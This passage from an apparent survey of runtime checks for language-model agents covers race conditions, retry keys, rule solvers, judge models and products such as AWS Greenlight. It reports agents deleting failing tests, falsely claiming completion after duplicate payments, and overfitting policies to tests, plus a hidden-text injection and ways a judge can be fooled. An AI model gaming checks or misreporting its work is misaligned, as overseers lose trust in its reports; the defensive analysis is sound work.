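This supports dividing the work. A program can check the booking time, the ticket class and the payee, while the judge decides only a narrow question, such as whether the customer accepted this particular change. The program then uses the judge's answer as an input that may be wrong. A wrong answer doesn't affect the other rules, but an attacker who fools the judge can still get past the rule that depends on that answer.

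"Reasonable" is harder, because people may disagree even when they know all the facts. A company could replace "reasonable compensation" with a limit of, say, $50, which a checker can enforce exactly, but some customers deserve more and others less. The limit works better as the most the agent may award on its own, with a person deciding on larger amounts.

People also need help to review formal rules. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) present a tool that uses automata and a language model to describe in readable form which requests a cloud access policy allows. In a test where people reviewed changes to policies, these descriptions raised accuracy on the hardest part from 39% to 93%. The descriptions were close but not always exact, with an average similarity of 0.93 to what the policies allowed.

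## Executing an approved action when the world may have changed

A checker with correct rules can still approve an action too early. Suppose one seat remains on a flight, and two agents, A and B, each try to book it for a different customer. A booking requires at least one free seat.

| Moment | Event | Free seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The checker reads the seat count and accepts A's booking | 1 |
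| 2 | The checker reads the seat count and accepts B's booking | 1 |
| 3 | A's booking runs | 0 |
| 4 | B's booking runs | −1 |

Both bookings pass the check, but only one can be valid. The basic guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the seat count changes between B's check and B's booking.

When a system acts on a check that is no longer valid, security researchers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Agents are prone to it because a model may take minutes to generate its output, or wait hours for a person's approval, before it acts. *Mind the Gap* (2025), the first study of the flaw in language-model agents, tested a combination of rewritten prompts, state monitoring and merged tools. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the combination only reduced the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%. In a small test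 in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same shared entry at once and silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

### Moving the last check into the write

Locking the flight record while an agent thinks would prevent the double booking, but it would also keep every other customer waiting. Databases often let everyone work at once instead, and abort a transaction if its data has changed. *CoAgent* (2026) argues that both methods work poorly for agents, because agents read widely and most changes to what they have read don't affect their plans.

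A better solution is an atomic commit, in which the database tests the condition and makes the change in one indivisible step. The booking becomes "reduce the number of free seats by one if at least one is left". The second booking to arrive fails, and the agent can look for another flight.

A version check is a simpler form of this. Every record carries a number that rises with each change. A system that read version 17 tells the database to write only if the record is still at version 17. Any change to the record therefore blocks the write, even a harmless one.

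*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and then waits for approval.

| Change during the wait | Version check | Check of the refund's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Block | Allow |
| The limit falls to £90 | Block | Allow |
| The limit falls to £50 | Block | Block |
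| Another worker issues the refund | Block | Block |

The refund limit may be stored in a policy record, separate from the order. In one test, the limit changed just after the last check of the conditions. When the database compared only the order's version, the invalid refund went through in all 100 trials. When it also compared the policy's version, it rejected all 100. This works only if the system that makes the payment can check both records in the same step.

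### How many harmless actions a guard blocks

Zheng and colleagues measured this difference in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They ran 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, on a PostgreSQL database. In most trials of the main test, a second program made a change between the check and the write. They ran 3,520 scripted decisions under each guard, including 1,600 in which the change was harmless.

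| Guard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check just before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Block after any change in the system | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Block if the record's version changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Recheck the action's conditions in the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The last figure is higher than the share of actions that were safe to run because safe completions also include cases where the second program had already produced the right result.

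The changed state made the planned action wrong in 45.5% of decisions, but the researchers set that proportion in advance, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. They also made every change occur in the gap. In a second test, changes arrived at random while the agent waited. Under heavy traffic with mostly harmful changes, unguarded writes were unsafe in 66.0% of attempts. A separate check just before the write reduced this to at most 0.2%, because few changes occurred in the short interval between the check and the write.

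Speed hardly separates the guards. The median write took 0.10 milliseconds with the version check and 0.19 with the recheck of conditions.

The system has to record the version number itself. When the guard relied on the number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen, and a wrong number sometimes matched the record's new version.

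Rechecking conditions protects only against the dangers they cover. Zheng and colleagues tested five others, and the guard missed all of them. In one, the agent deleted an unused file just as another job started to use it. The version check missed this too, because the new reference was in a different table. Adding that table to the condition helped when the reference was already saved, but not when the two operations overlapped. The unsafe deletions stopped only when both operations had to lock the file's record first, which raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

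The guard's message also affected how often four small open models retried an unsafe action after a justified block. When they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, they retried it in 48.2% of cases. With the current data, the rate was 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the message also said that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6% when the message named the condition and the observed value.

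### Retrying without acting twice

When a call times out, it may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without the result being visible yet (*RetryBench*, 2026). The agent should retry if the call failed, but in the other two cases a retry could repeat the action, for example by charging a customer twice.

The standard protection against executing an operation twice is a retry key, also called an idempotency key. The system attaches a unique key to an operation and sends the same key with every retry. The service carries out the operation at most once per key and answers repeats with the original result. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* computes the key from the agent, the type of action, its inputs and a time window. The system should store the key, since recomputing it in a later window would give a different one.

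*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking whether an action has run before retrying it can't replace idempotency keys. Suppose a payment request times out, and it may either never run or run an hour later. Until the hour is up, every lookup gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that retries within the hour to complete the payment in the first case will therefore also retry in the second, where the customer pays twice. Waiting solves the problem only if the delay has a known limit.

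Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for payments, email and similar tasks. When a request had succeeded and only the response was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked its status before retrying. Their duplicate rate was 56% when the request was still in progress and 74% when the network delivered it twice. Offering retry keys on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key at first or changed it on the retry. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

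The service must save the key and the effect in the same atomic step. The system in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) saves them separately, so a retry after a lost confirmation could record the same call twice.

### Undoing what has already happened

A trip may need a flight, a hotel and a car from three companies, and no single database can commit all three bookings together. If one booking fails, the system has to run compensating actions, such as cancelling the others.

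Some actions cannot be undone. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether the system can undo or delay them. In its travel example, the reservations run immediately, but the system holds back the confirmation email and tells the agent that the email is queued. The system sends the email once all the steps have succeeded and no earlier conflicting work remains. If the flight booking fails, the system discards the email and cancels the other reservations.

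Compensation can leave some effects of an action in place. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and other customers may have seen the room as taken. If a task has two irreversible actions and only one succeeds, Atomix can only report the problem.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, using GPT-4.1 and a 30% chance of an injected fault in each call. Atomix completed 17 tasks without leftover effects or duplicates. Restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying from there completed 16, and the other six methods each completed zero to two. Atomix had no clear advantage over checkpoints in this test, but restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email. In a separate test, Atomix sent all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. That result depends on tools being labeled correctly, because Atomix would immediately run any tool marked as reversible.

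### Mnemosyne: admitting proposals to a shared record

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, combine several of these methods. Any language model, solver or other program may submit a package that contains a proposed change, the records it concerns, its assumptions and its evidence. Who submitted it makes no difference to the verdict. A program then follows these steps:

1. Parse the package and check its retry key and the records over which it could conflict with other proposals.
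2. Read the current state, leaving out changes that the system has since cancelled or replaced.
3. Apply the rules about allowed transitions, outdated assumptions and dependencies.
4. Handle conflicting proposals one at a time, or reject them.
5. Save the change and update the current state in one atomic step, or record why the proposal failed.

Calls to outside services wait in a queue until the change is saved, and they carry retry keys.

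In Chang and Geng's example, a father is due to pick up a grandmother on his way home from the airport for Thanksgiving dinner. His flight is late, so a language model makes a new schedule. The schedule allows too little time for rush-hour traffic and leaves out the grandmother's pickup. Mnemosyne rejects it on both counts, because the drive can't be done in the time allowed and a new schedule can't simply drop a committed obligation.

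Repairs must meet an extra requirement, because an agent can make a failing software test disappear by deleting it. Mnemosyne accepts a repair only if an executable rule confirms that the original failure is resolved, or if the evidence of the failure stays in the current record. A repair that fixes nothing can therefore still pass, but it can't remove the evidence of the failure.

Chang and Geng used nine benchmarks to compare Mnemosyne with systems deliberately built without the relevant rules. In one benchmark, two of these systems each accepted all 20 repairs that destroyed evidence, while Mnemosyne accepted only the eight valid repairs. In another, Mnemosyne received 80 simultaneous proposals for a limited resource and committed only the 32 valid ones. These tests show that the code follows its rules in the chosen cases.

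The comparison with Temporal, a workflow engine, had only four cases. With conventional guardrails, Temporal committed one valid change and three invalid ones. Adding Mnemosyne's admission step stopped the three invalid changes. The guardrails had no rules against these faults, and Chang and Geng acknowledge that developers could write such rules.

Four language models also proposed 40 responses to disruptions in plans already under way. Mnemosyne admitted 24 and rejected 16, four of them for explicit safety violations such as changing too much of the plan. It admitted no invalid changes, but the admission rules also defined which changes were invalid.

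Admission reduced throughput by 5.2% to 6.6% compared with saving the same changes to a local database without admission. In a separate load test, throughput peaked at eight worker processes and fell by about 60% at sixteen, so the low overhead may not hold in a large deployment.

### PatchBoard: testing a change on a copy

*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses teams of agents that work on one task. Such agents usually coordinate through messages, so one agent may treat another's guess as fact. In PatchBoard, they instead propose small edits to a shared structured record. A program applies each edit to a temporary copy and checks the edit's format, whether the agent may change that field, and whether the resulting record obeys the schema and other rules. If every check passes, the system commits the edit. Otherwise, it logs the rejected edit and leaves the shared record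 unchanged. An edit can also require that a field still has the value the agent saw, which works like a version check on that field.

Zhang and colleagues ran 630 episodes of ALFWorld's household tasks with the same language model in each system. LangGraph organizes agents as a graph, and Flock gives them a shared workspace.

| System | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 30.8% | 368,300 |
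| Flock | 61.6% | 64,200 |
| PatchBoard | 84.6% | 45,500 |

These figures imply that PatchBoard and Flock used about the same number of tokens per episode, roughly 38,500 and 39,500, so PatchBoard used fewer tokens per solved task because it solved more tasks. The systems also divided the work among their agents differently, so the improvement can't be attributed to validation alone. Removing either the validated edits or the limits on how much of the record each agent saw hurt performance badly.

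One representative run used 40,300 tokens, of which about 8,100, or a fifth, went to designing the schema, supplying it to the agents, verifying actions and repairing rejected ones.

Zhang and colleagues also injected several types of faults, 200 of each. No malformed or unauthorized edits reached PatchBoard's record, while a structured shared memory without the same checks accepted 23% of edits with invalid syntax and 52% of unauthorized ones. But PatchBoard accepted 43% of false claims, since a false statement can have the right format and come from an agent with permission to write it.

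### Checking remembered facts before acting

An agent that remembers facts from earlier sessions may act on them weeks later. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago. Whether the agent should confirm the address depends on what it is about to ship.

Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, confirming it costs $3, and cancelling the shipment costs $20. If the check is perfectly reliable, the expected cost of checking is $5, which is $3 for the check plus 10% of the $20 cancellation cost. For documents worth $10, the expected loss from shipping unchecked is $1, so the agent should ship them without checking. For an item worth $1,000, the expected loss is $100, so the agent should check first.

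If the check is right only 90% of the time, an address that passes it still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong. For an item worth $5,000, that leaves an expected loss of about $61, more than the $20 cost of cancelling. The agent would therefore have to cancel whether the address passed or failed. Since a check is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision, the agent should save the $3 and cancel immediately.

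AMV-Guard, a system by Wang and colleagues, identifies the facts that an action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and uses those estimates to choose what to check. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of simulated tools, it allowed all of the safe actions and none of the unsafe ones. A version that didn't adapt its checks to earlier answers did equally well but spent about 50% more on checking. Checking everything still led to harmful actions in 23.67% of cases, presumably because some facts had no reliable check.

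These figures leave out cases where the agent had chosen the wrong action to begin with. With those included, 7.03% of episodes ended in harm.

The results were much weaker on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, where Wang and colleagues tested only the decision rule, not the full system. The rule allowed 70.53% of safe actions and 15.79% of unsafe ones. Compared with using no gate, it reduced harmful actions from 18.95% of cases to 7.89%, but it also reduced task success from 35.5% to 28.0%. AMV-Guard also can't check a fact it doesn't recognize as relevant.

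### When a tool breaks its own contract

All these methods rely on outside systems behaving as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 34 tools from four agent benchmarks with their descriptions and confirmed seven defects. In τ²-bench, the tool that adds mobile data is supposed to refuse suspended phone lines, but a developer had disabled that check. The tool added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and billed the customer $80. In the airline domain, cancelling a booking doesn't release its seats, so a compensating cancellation would leave them unavailable.

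Public tools have similar problems. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the underlying code. The tools came from 2,214 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The model found a mismatch in 9.93% of them. Some tools lacked a function in their description, and others had undisclosed side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere.

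An atomic commit can't prevent an effect that the specification leaves out, and a retry key works only if the service honors it. Monitoring can catch some of these faults afterwards. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) compares each tool's result with patterns from earlier successful runs or with the tool's published schema, and alerts the agent to a mismatch. But a tool can return a normal-looking result that is false. In MedAgentBench, a clinical benchmark that Bellibatlu and colleagues examined, the software reports to the agent that every write succeeded but never changes a patient's record. The agent could discover this only by reading the record again.

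## Deployed systems and the strength of the published evidence

In 2026, several large software companies began offering such checks for agents that handle real customers, money and data. Public accounts explain in some detail how these products work but contain almost no measurements of how well they work.

### AWS Greenlight

Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Greenlight as a preview in December 2026. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a company sets it up. A language model drafts rules from materials the company selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. A reasoning program then looks for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. People can see which scenarios and recorded calls a change would block before they accept it.

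Once people approve the rules, Greenlight installs them either at a gateway that the agent's tool calls pass through or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. Both are outside the agent's program, so the agent can't edit the rules. Greenlight also blocks every tool and network address that the company hasn't explicitly allowed.

In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the industry analyst Frank Dickson regards the analysis of the rules as the main advance, because AWS's gateway and a Microsoft toolkit could already block calls from outside the agent. According to Dickson, the solver checks every order in which an agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. For example, permission to read customer records and permission to post to an outside website may each look harmless, but together they allow a leak. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026)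 also reports that Greenlight looks for such combinations.

Dickson's account of AWS's documentation lists several limits on what the proofs cover:

- The analysis assumes that tools report correctly, so it doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified".
- A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling.
- Greenlight knows who is a manager only if a rule or a tool call supplies that fact.
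- The access check covers the gateway that the company names and doesn't show that the agent can't reach a different one.
- Some checks end without a verdict.

The first and fourth limits correspond to the basic guarantee's assumptions that the record of the state is accurate and that no action can bypass the checker. Dickson adds that mathematics can show that a set of rules is consistent, but not that it is right.

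If an action breaks a rule, Greenlight blocks it. The launch reports don't describe the message the agent then receives or how often it may try again, so readers can't judge from them how well agents recover. They do describe a slower kind of correction, which changes the rules rather than repairing the rejected action. The company can supply records of recent activity, and Greenlight proposes rule changes for people to approve.

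The launch reports also contain no figures for how many forbidden calls the checks missed, how many harmless calls they blocked, or how much delay they added. When AWS introduced policies at its gateway in December 2025, it promised checks "while maintaining operational speed" but gave no measurement of the delay.

The most prominent number from the launch comes from an illustrative calculation. *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman said a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35%. The exact value is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8%, if errors are independent and a single one ruins the task. Greenlight would stop only the errors that break a rule, so an agent that books a permitted flight on the wrong day would still fail.

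*Amazon Web Services launches Greenlight for AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) names 17 companies looking to use the service. Delta Air Lines wants to verify that agents acting for travelers follow its policies, and LoanLogics, which audits mortgages, wants to show why a loan passed review. These are mostly plans, so they provide little evidence of performance. AWS says that users can create a set of rules in hours or minutes. But Millward reports that Garman told consulting firms at the same conference that customers need the firms' help to put the tools into practice.

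### Proving what a policy permits

Solvers are useful for policies because a small change in wording can grant more than its author intended. Suppose an agent may read a code repository, and a developer wants to let it post comments too. The developer writes a rule that allows every kind of write. To compare the policies, a solver searches for a request x that satisfies

New(x) ∧ ¬Old(x),

meaning that the new policy allows x and the old one did not. Among the answers is a request to delete a branch. An ordinary test would reveal this only if somebody had thought to try a deletion. If the developer then adds a condition that x isn't a comment and the solver proves that no answer remains, the change grants nothing except comments.

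Several companies now offer tools for checking agents' permissions and actions. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, includes a Policy Prover that verifies which permissions a policy grants. During execution, a separate supervisor checks the agent's outbound requests and can allow a read while blocking a write through the same interface. The supervisor also holds the real passwords and keys for outside services and uses them only after a request passes. This makes the supervisor harder to bypass, because an agent that found another route to a service would still lack the credentials.

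Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a framework that uses the solver Z3 to prove properties of rules in the Common Expression Language, a notation for conditions. Google is concerned because agents now write policies themselves, and an agent can fit a policy so closely to the existing tests that the policy passes them all but fails on other inputs.

AWS's gateway uses Cedar, a language for access rules, because people can read the rules and programs can analyze them. A company can also describe a rule in English. AWS then generates candidate rules, compares them with the tools' schemas, and checks whether they allow too much, allow too little, or contain a condition that can never be true. NOMOS runs a similar check for conditions that no tool can satisfy.

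Rules about earlier events are harder to analyze. InfoQ (2026) describes an AWS example in which an agent attempts three transfers of $2,000 at the same time under a limit of $5,000. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three because no response has arrived yet, but changing one word so that the policy adds up requests blocks the third.

Rules that depend on earlier events are written in Dogwood, AWS's policy language for conditions over time. AWS acknowledges that checks may take longer as the log of events grows and that Cedar's analysis tools don't support these conditions. A company that adopts these more expressive rules can therefore lose the ability to prove what its policies permit. Dickson says Greenlight both supports rules about earlier events and analyzes every order of calls, but the launch reports don't explain whether it uses Dogwood or how it avoids this trade-off.

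### Google's judge model

Google's semantic governance policies, which entered preview in November 2026, use a language model to judge each tool call. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* that the model compares the proposed call with the user's request and with rules that the company writes in plain language. The call runs only if it passes both checks. Otherwise, the service replaces the agent's whole response with a denial message and logs the judging model's reasons.

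Google's example is a finance agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Under a company rule, quarterly results may be sent only to company addresses until the earnings announcement.

| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Allowed | The address is internal |
| Email the results to an outside investor | Blocked | The company rule forbids it |
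| Delete drafts, as hidden text in a document instructs | Blocked | The user didn't ask for it |

A symbolic checker could test the address and the date exactly, but it couldn't easily determine whether an email in ordinary prose reveals the quarter's results. A judge model is useful for that. The third case resembles the attacks that Sapien addresses by writing its policy before the agent reads anything. Google's judge bases its decision on the conversation, so an attacker's text can reach the judge too if the conversation includes documents the agent has read.

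Google warns that verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them. It presents the service as an addition to other controls and recommends starting with a dry run, in which the judge records verdicts without blocking anything. The judge also relies on the agent's instructions for relevant facts, such as the earnings date. The service doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece.

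Pogorelec's article gives no error rates for the judge. A company could estimate them from the dry run by having people label a sample of the calls. If the sample included about 300 harmless calls and the judge blocked none of them, the company could be 95% confident that the judge blocks fewer than 1% of harmless calls, provided the sample resembles later traffic. Dickson recommends a similar trial for Greenlight's rules, since a symbolic checker applies its rules consistently but the rules may be wrong.

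### Measurements from a production agent

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) gives more detailed numbers for Leni, an AI business analyst that works on spreadsheets, documents and research questions. It breaks down Leni's performance into the contributions of scaffolding (the prompts, tools and planning around the main model), specialist models and verification loops. Dastidar works for Leni's maker, so this is a vendor's test of its own product, although the paper reports several unflattering results.

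For spreadsheets, Claude Opus 4.6 edits and saves a workbook. LibreOffice then recalculates all the formulas, and a separate program reads the values back. A specialist model with about four billion parameters checks these values against the task. If it finds a discrepancy, Opus makes a correction and the specialist checks again, for at most two rounds. The recalculation is exact, but the comparison relies on the specialist model's judgment.

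The tests also covered GAIA, a set of questions that require many tool calls, and BullshitBench, whose questions contain invented premises that the agent should reject.

| Benchmark | Main model alone | With scaffolding and routing | Full system | Gain from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (400 tasks) | 80.25% | 89.75% | 91.25% | 1.5 points |
| GAIA (165) | about 60% | about 74% | 75.2% | about 1 point |
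| BullshitBench, with Opus (100) | 87% | – | 97% | Not separated |

On spreadsheets, the loop contributed 1.5 of the 11 points. The other 9.5 points are less certain, because the figure for the model alone comes from a public leaderboard where the model received a three-line prompt. The first two GAIA figures are internal estimates. Leni's maker earlier reported 77.6% on GAIA, but that figure mixed scores from single attempts with scores from the best of several. Dastidar regraded all the stored runs and corrected the figure to 75.2%.

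The spreadsheet loop checked 397 workbooks, 40 of which contained errors. It flagged 8 of these, and Opus repaired 6. It flagged none of the 357 correct workbooks, so it had no chance to damage good work. In the terms of the repair model, the false rejection rate was zero and the false acceptance rate was 80%. If the specialist had caught all 40 faulty workbooks and Opus had still repaired three-quarters of what it received, the score would have risen by about six more percentage points.

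In a separate run, Opus replaced the smaller specialist model and compared the values itself, and the number of rescued workbooks fell from 6 to 2. Dastidar attributes the difference to the smaller model's independence and specialized training. The experiment can't separate their effects because it didn't include an independent model without that training. Chance could also explain part of the drop, since the counts are small and come from single runs.

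Leni's loop checks results after execution, so it can catch errors that a check beforehand would miss. The repaired workbooks mostly had formulas that LibreOffice evaluated differently than Opus had assumed, outdated stored values, or formats that changed on recalculation. In each case the proposed edit could look correct, and a checker would have needed an exact model of the spreadsheet program to predict the fault. Running the program was simpler.

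The late check is acceptable because the agent can still edit the workbook before delivering it. Checking after a payment or an email would be too late. A check of the results can also miss a forbidden action that produces the right answer, such as copying the correct figure from a salary file the agent had no permission to open. Tether's disposable layer combines the two approaches for command-line agents.

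By Leni's internal estimate, each call to the spreadsheet specialist costs about a tenth as much as the same call to a frontier model. Dastidar doesn't report how much delay the loop adds.

### The systematic review and its certainty ratings

The survey by Dantas and colleagues is a systematic review, which selects studies by a stated procedure. They searched six databases between May 20 and 29, 2026, for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behavior of language-model agents, and found 71 distinct records. One reviewer excluded 24 by title and abstract and 9 more after reading the full text, which left 38 studies. To check that reviewer's work, three of the researchers independently screened the results of a repeated search. Their agreement was high, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

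They then assessed each study for bias, using criteria such as whether it had adequate baselines and disclosed its failures.

| Risk of bias | Studies | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | Large benchmark study with several models and domains |
| Moderate | 14 | Peer-reviewed, but with selected benchmarks and no independent replication |
| High | 12 | Preprint or early work with a thin evaluation |
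| Not applicable | 6 | No testable claim about verification |

Dantas and colleagues rated the field's main claims using GRADE, a four-level scale from medical research. Seven of the nine claims received the lowest level, "very low", because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. Further studies are therefore likely to produce substantially different figures. The rating applies to measured quantities, such as how often a checker blocks harmless work. It doesn't weaken a proof that a checker enforces its rules, because the proof depends on its assumptions and not on the number of experiments.

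Their own summary is sometimes less cautious than these ratings. They call the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding in their corpus, while noting that it rests on a single study and needs replication. They also attribute the low rate of safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes, although safe success in that study was also near zero without a verifier. The summary reports ProbGuard's 65.37% reduction in unsafe behavior but omits the accompanying drop in completed tasks.

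### Gaps in the review's coverage

Dantas and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their search. They didn't preregister the protocol, although they settled it before searching. They also didn't keep the number of hits from each database or individual records of the nine studies they excluded after full reading, so nobody can recheck those exclusions one by one.

Dantas and colleagues also used search terms that favored certain years. Their review covers 2022 to 2026, and all eight search strings included years as ordinary keywords, but none included 2022 or 2026. A paper from 2026 could still match, but it was less likely to appear. An extra search for 22 systems and authors found nothing new, but this is weak evidence that the main search was complete, because those names came from the main search.

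The field changed quickly after May, so the review can't show how well the newest systems perform. An informal search up to August 30 found four more studies, which Dantas and colleagues cite as supporting evidence but leave out of the 38. NOMOS and OntoAct appeared in October 2026, and Soteria in November.

It also doesn't record who funded the studies. This matters because companies that sell agents or checking tools conduct some of the research, as with Leni.

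### The same few benchmarks

Even a complete search would have found many studies that share the same tests. For tool-using agents, the experiments on Agent-C, PolicyGuard, NOMOS, Soteria and the verifier tax all used the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench or its successor. The systems and models differ, so similar results from these studies would be partly independent, but they would all concern the same two fictional companies.

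The airline set has only 50 tasks. If an agent solves 25 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks runs from about 37% to 63%. Comparing two systems on the same tasks gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, and repeated runs reduce the effect of the model's randomness, but neither method tests the systems on new policies or new kinds of requests.

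Repeated use also lets researchers adapt to a benchmark. Someone who writes rules for the airline policy can learn from earlier papers which clauses cause trouble, and people corrected Soteria's formulas while they audited its results. A company with an unfamiliar policy has no such history. Tests with τ-bench's simulated customers also can't show how often real people would abandon a conversation because a checker made the agent ask for one more confirmation.
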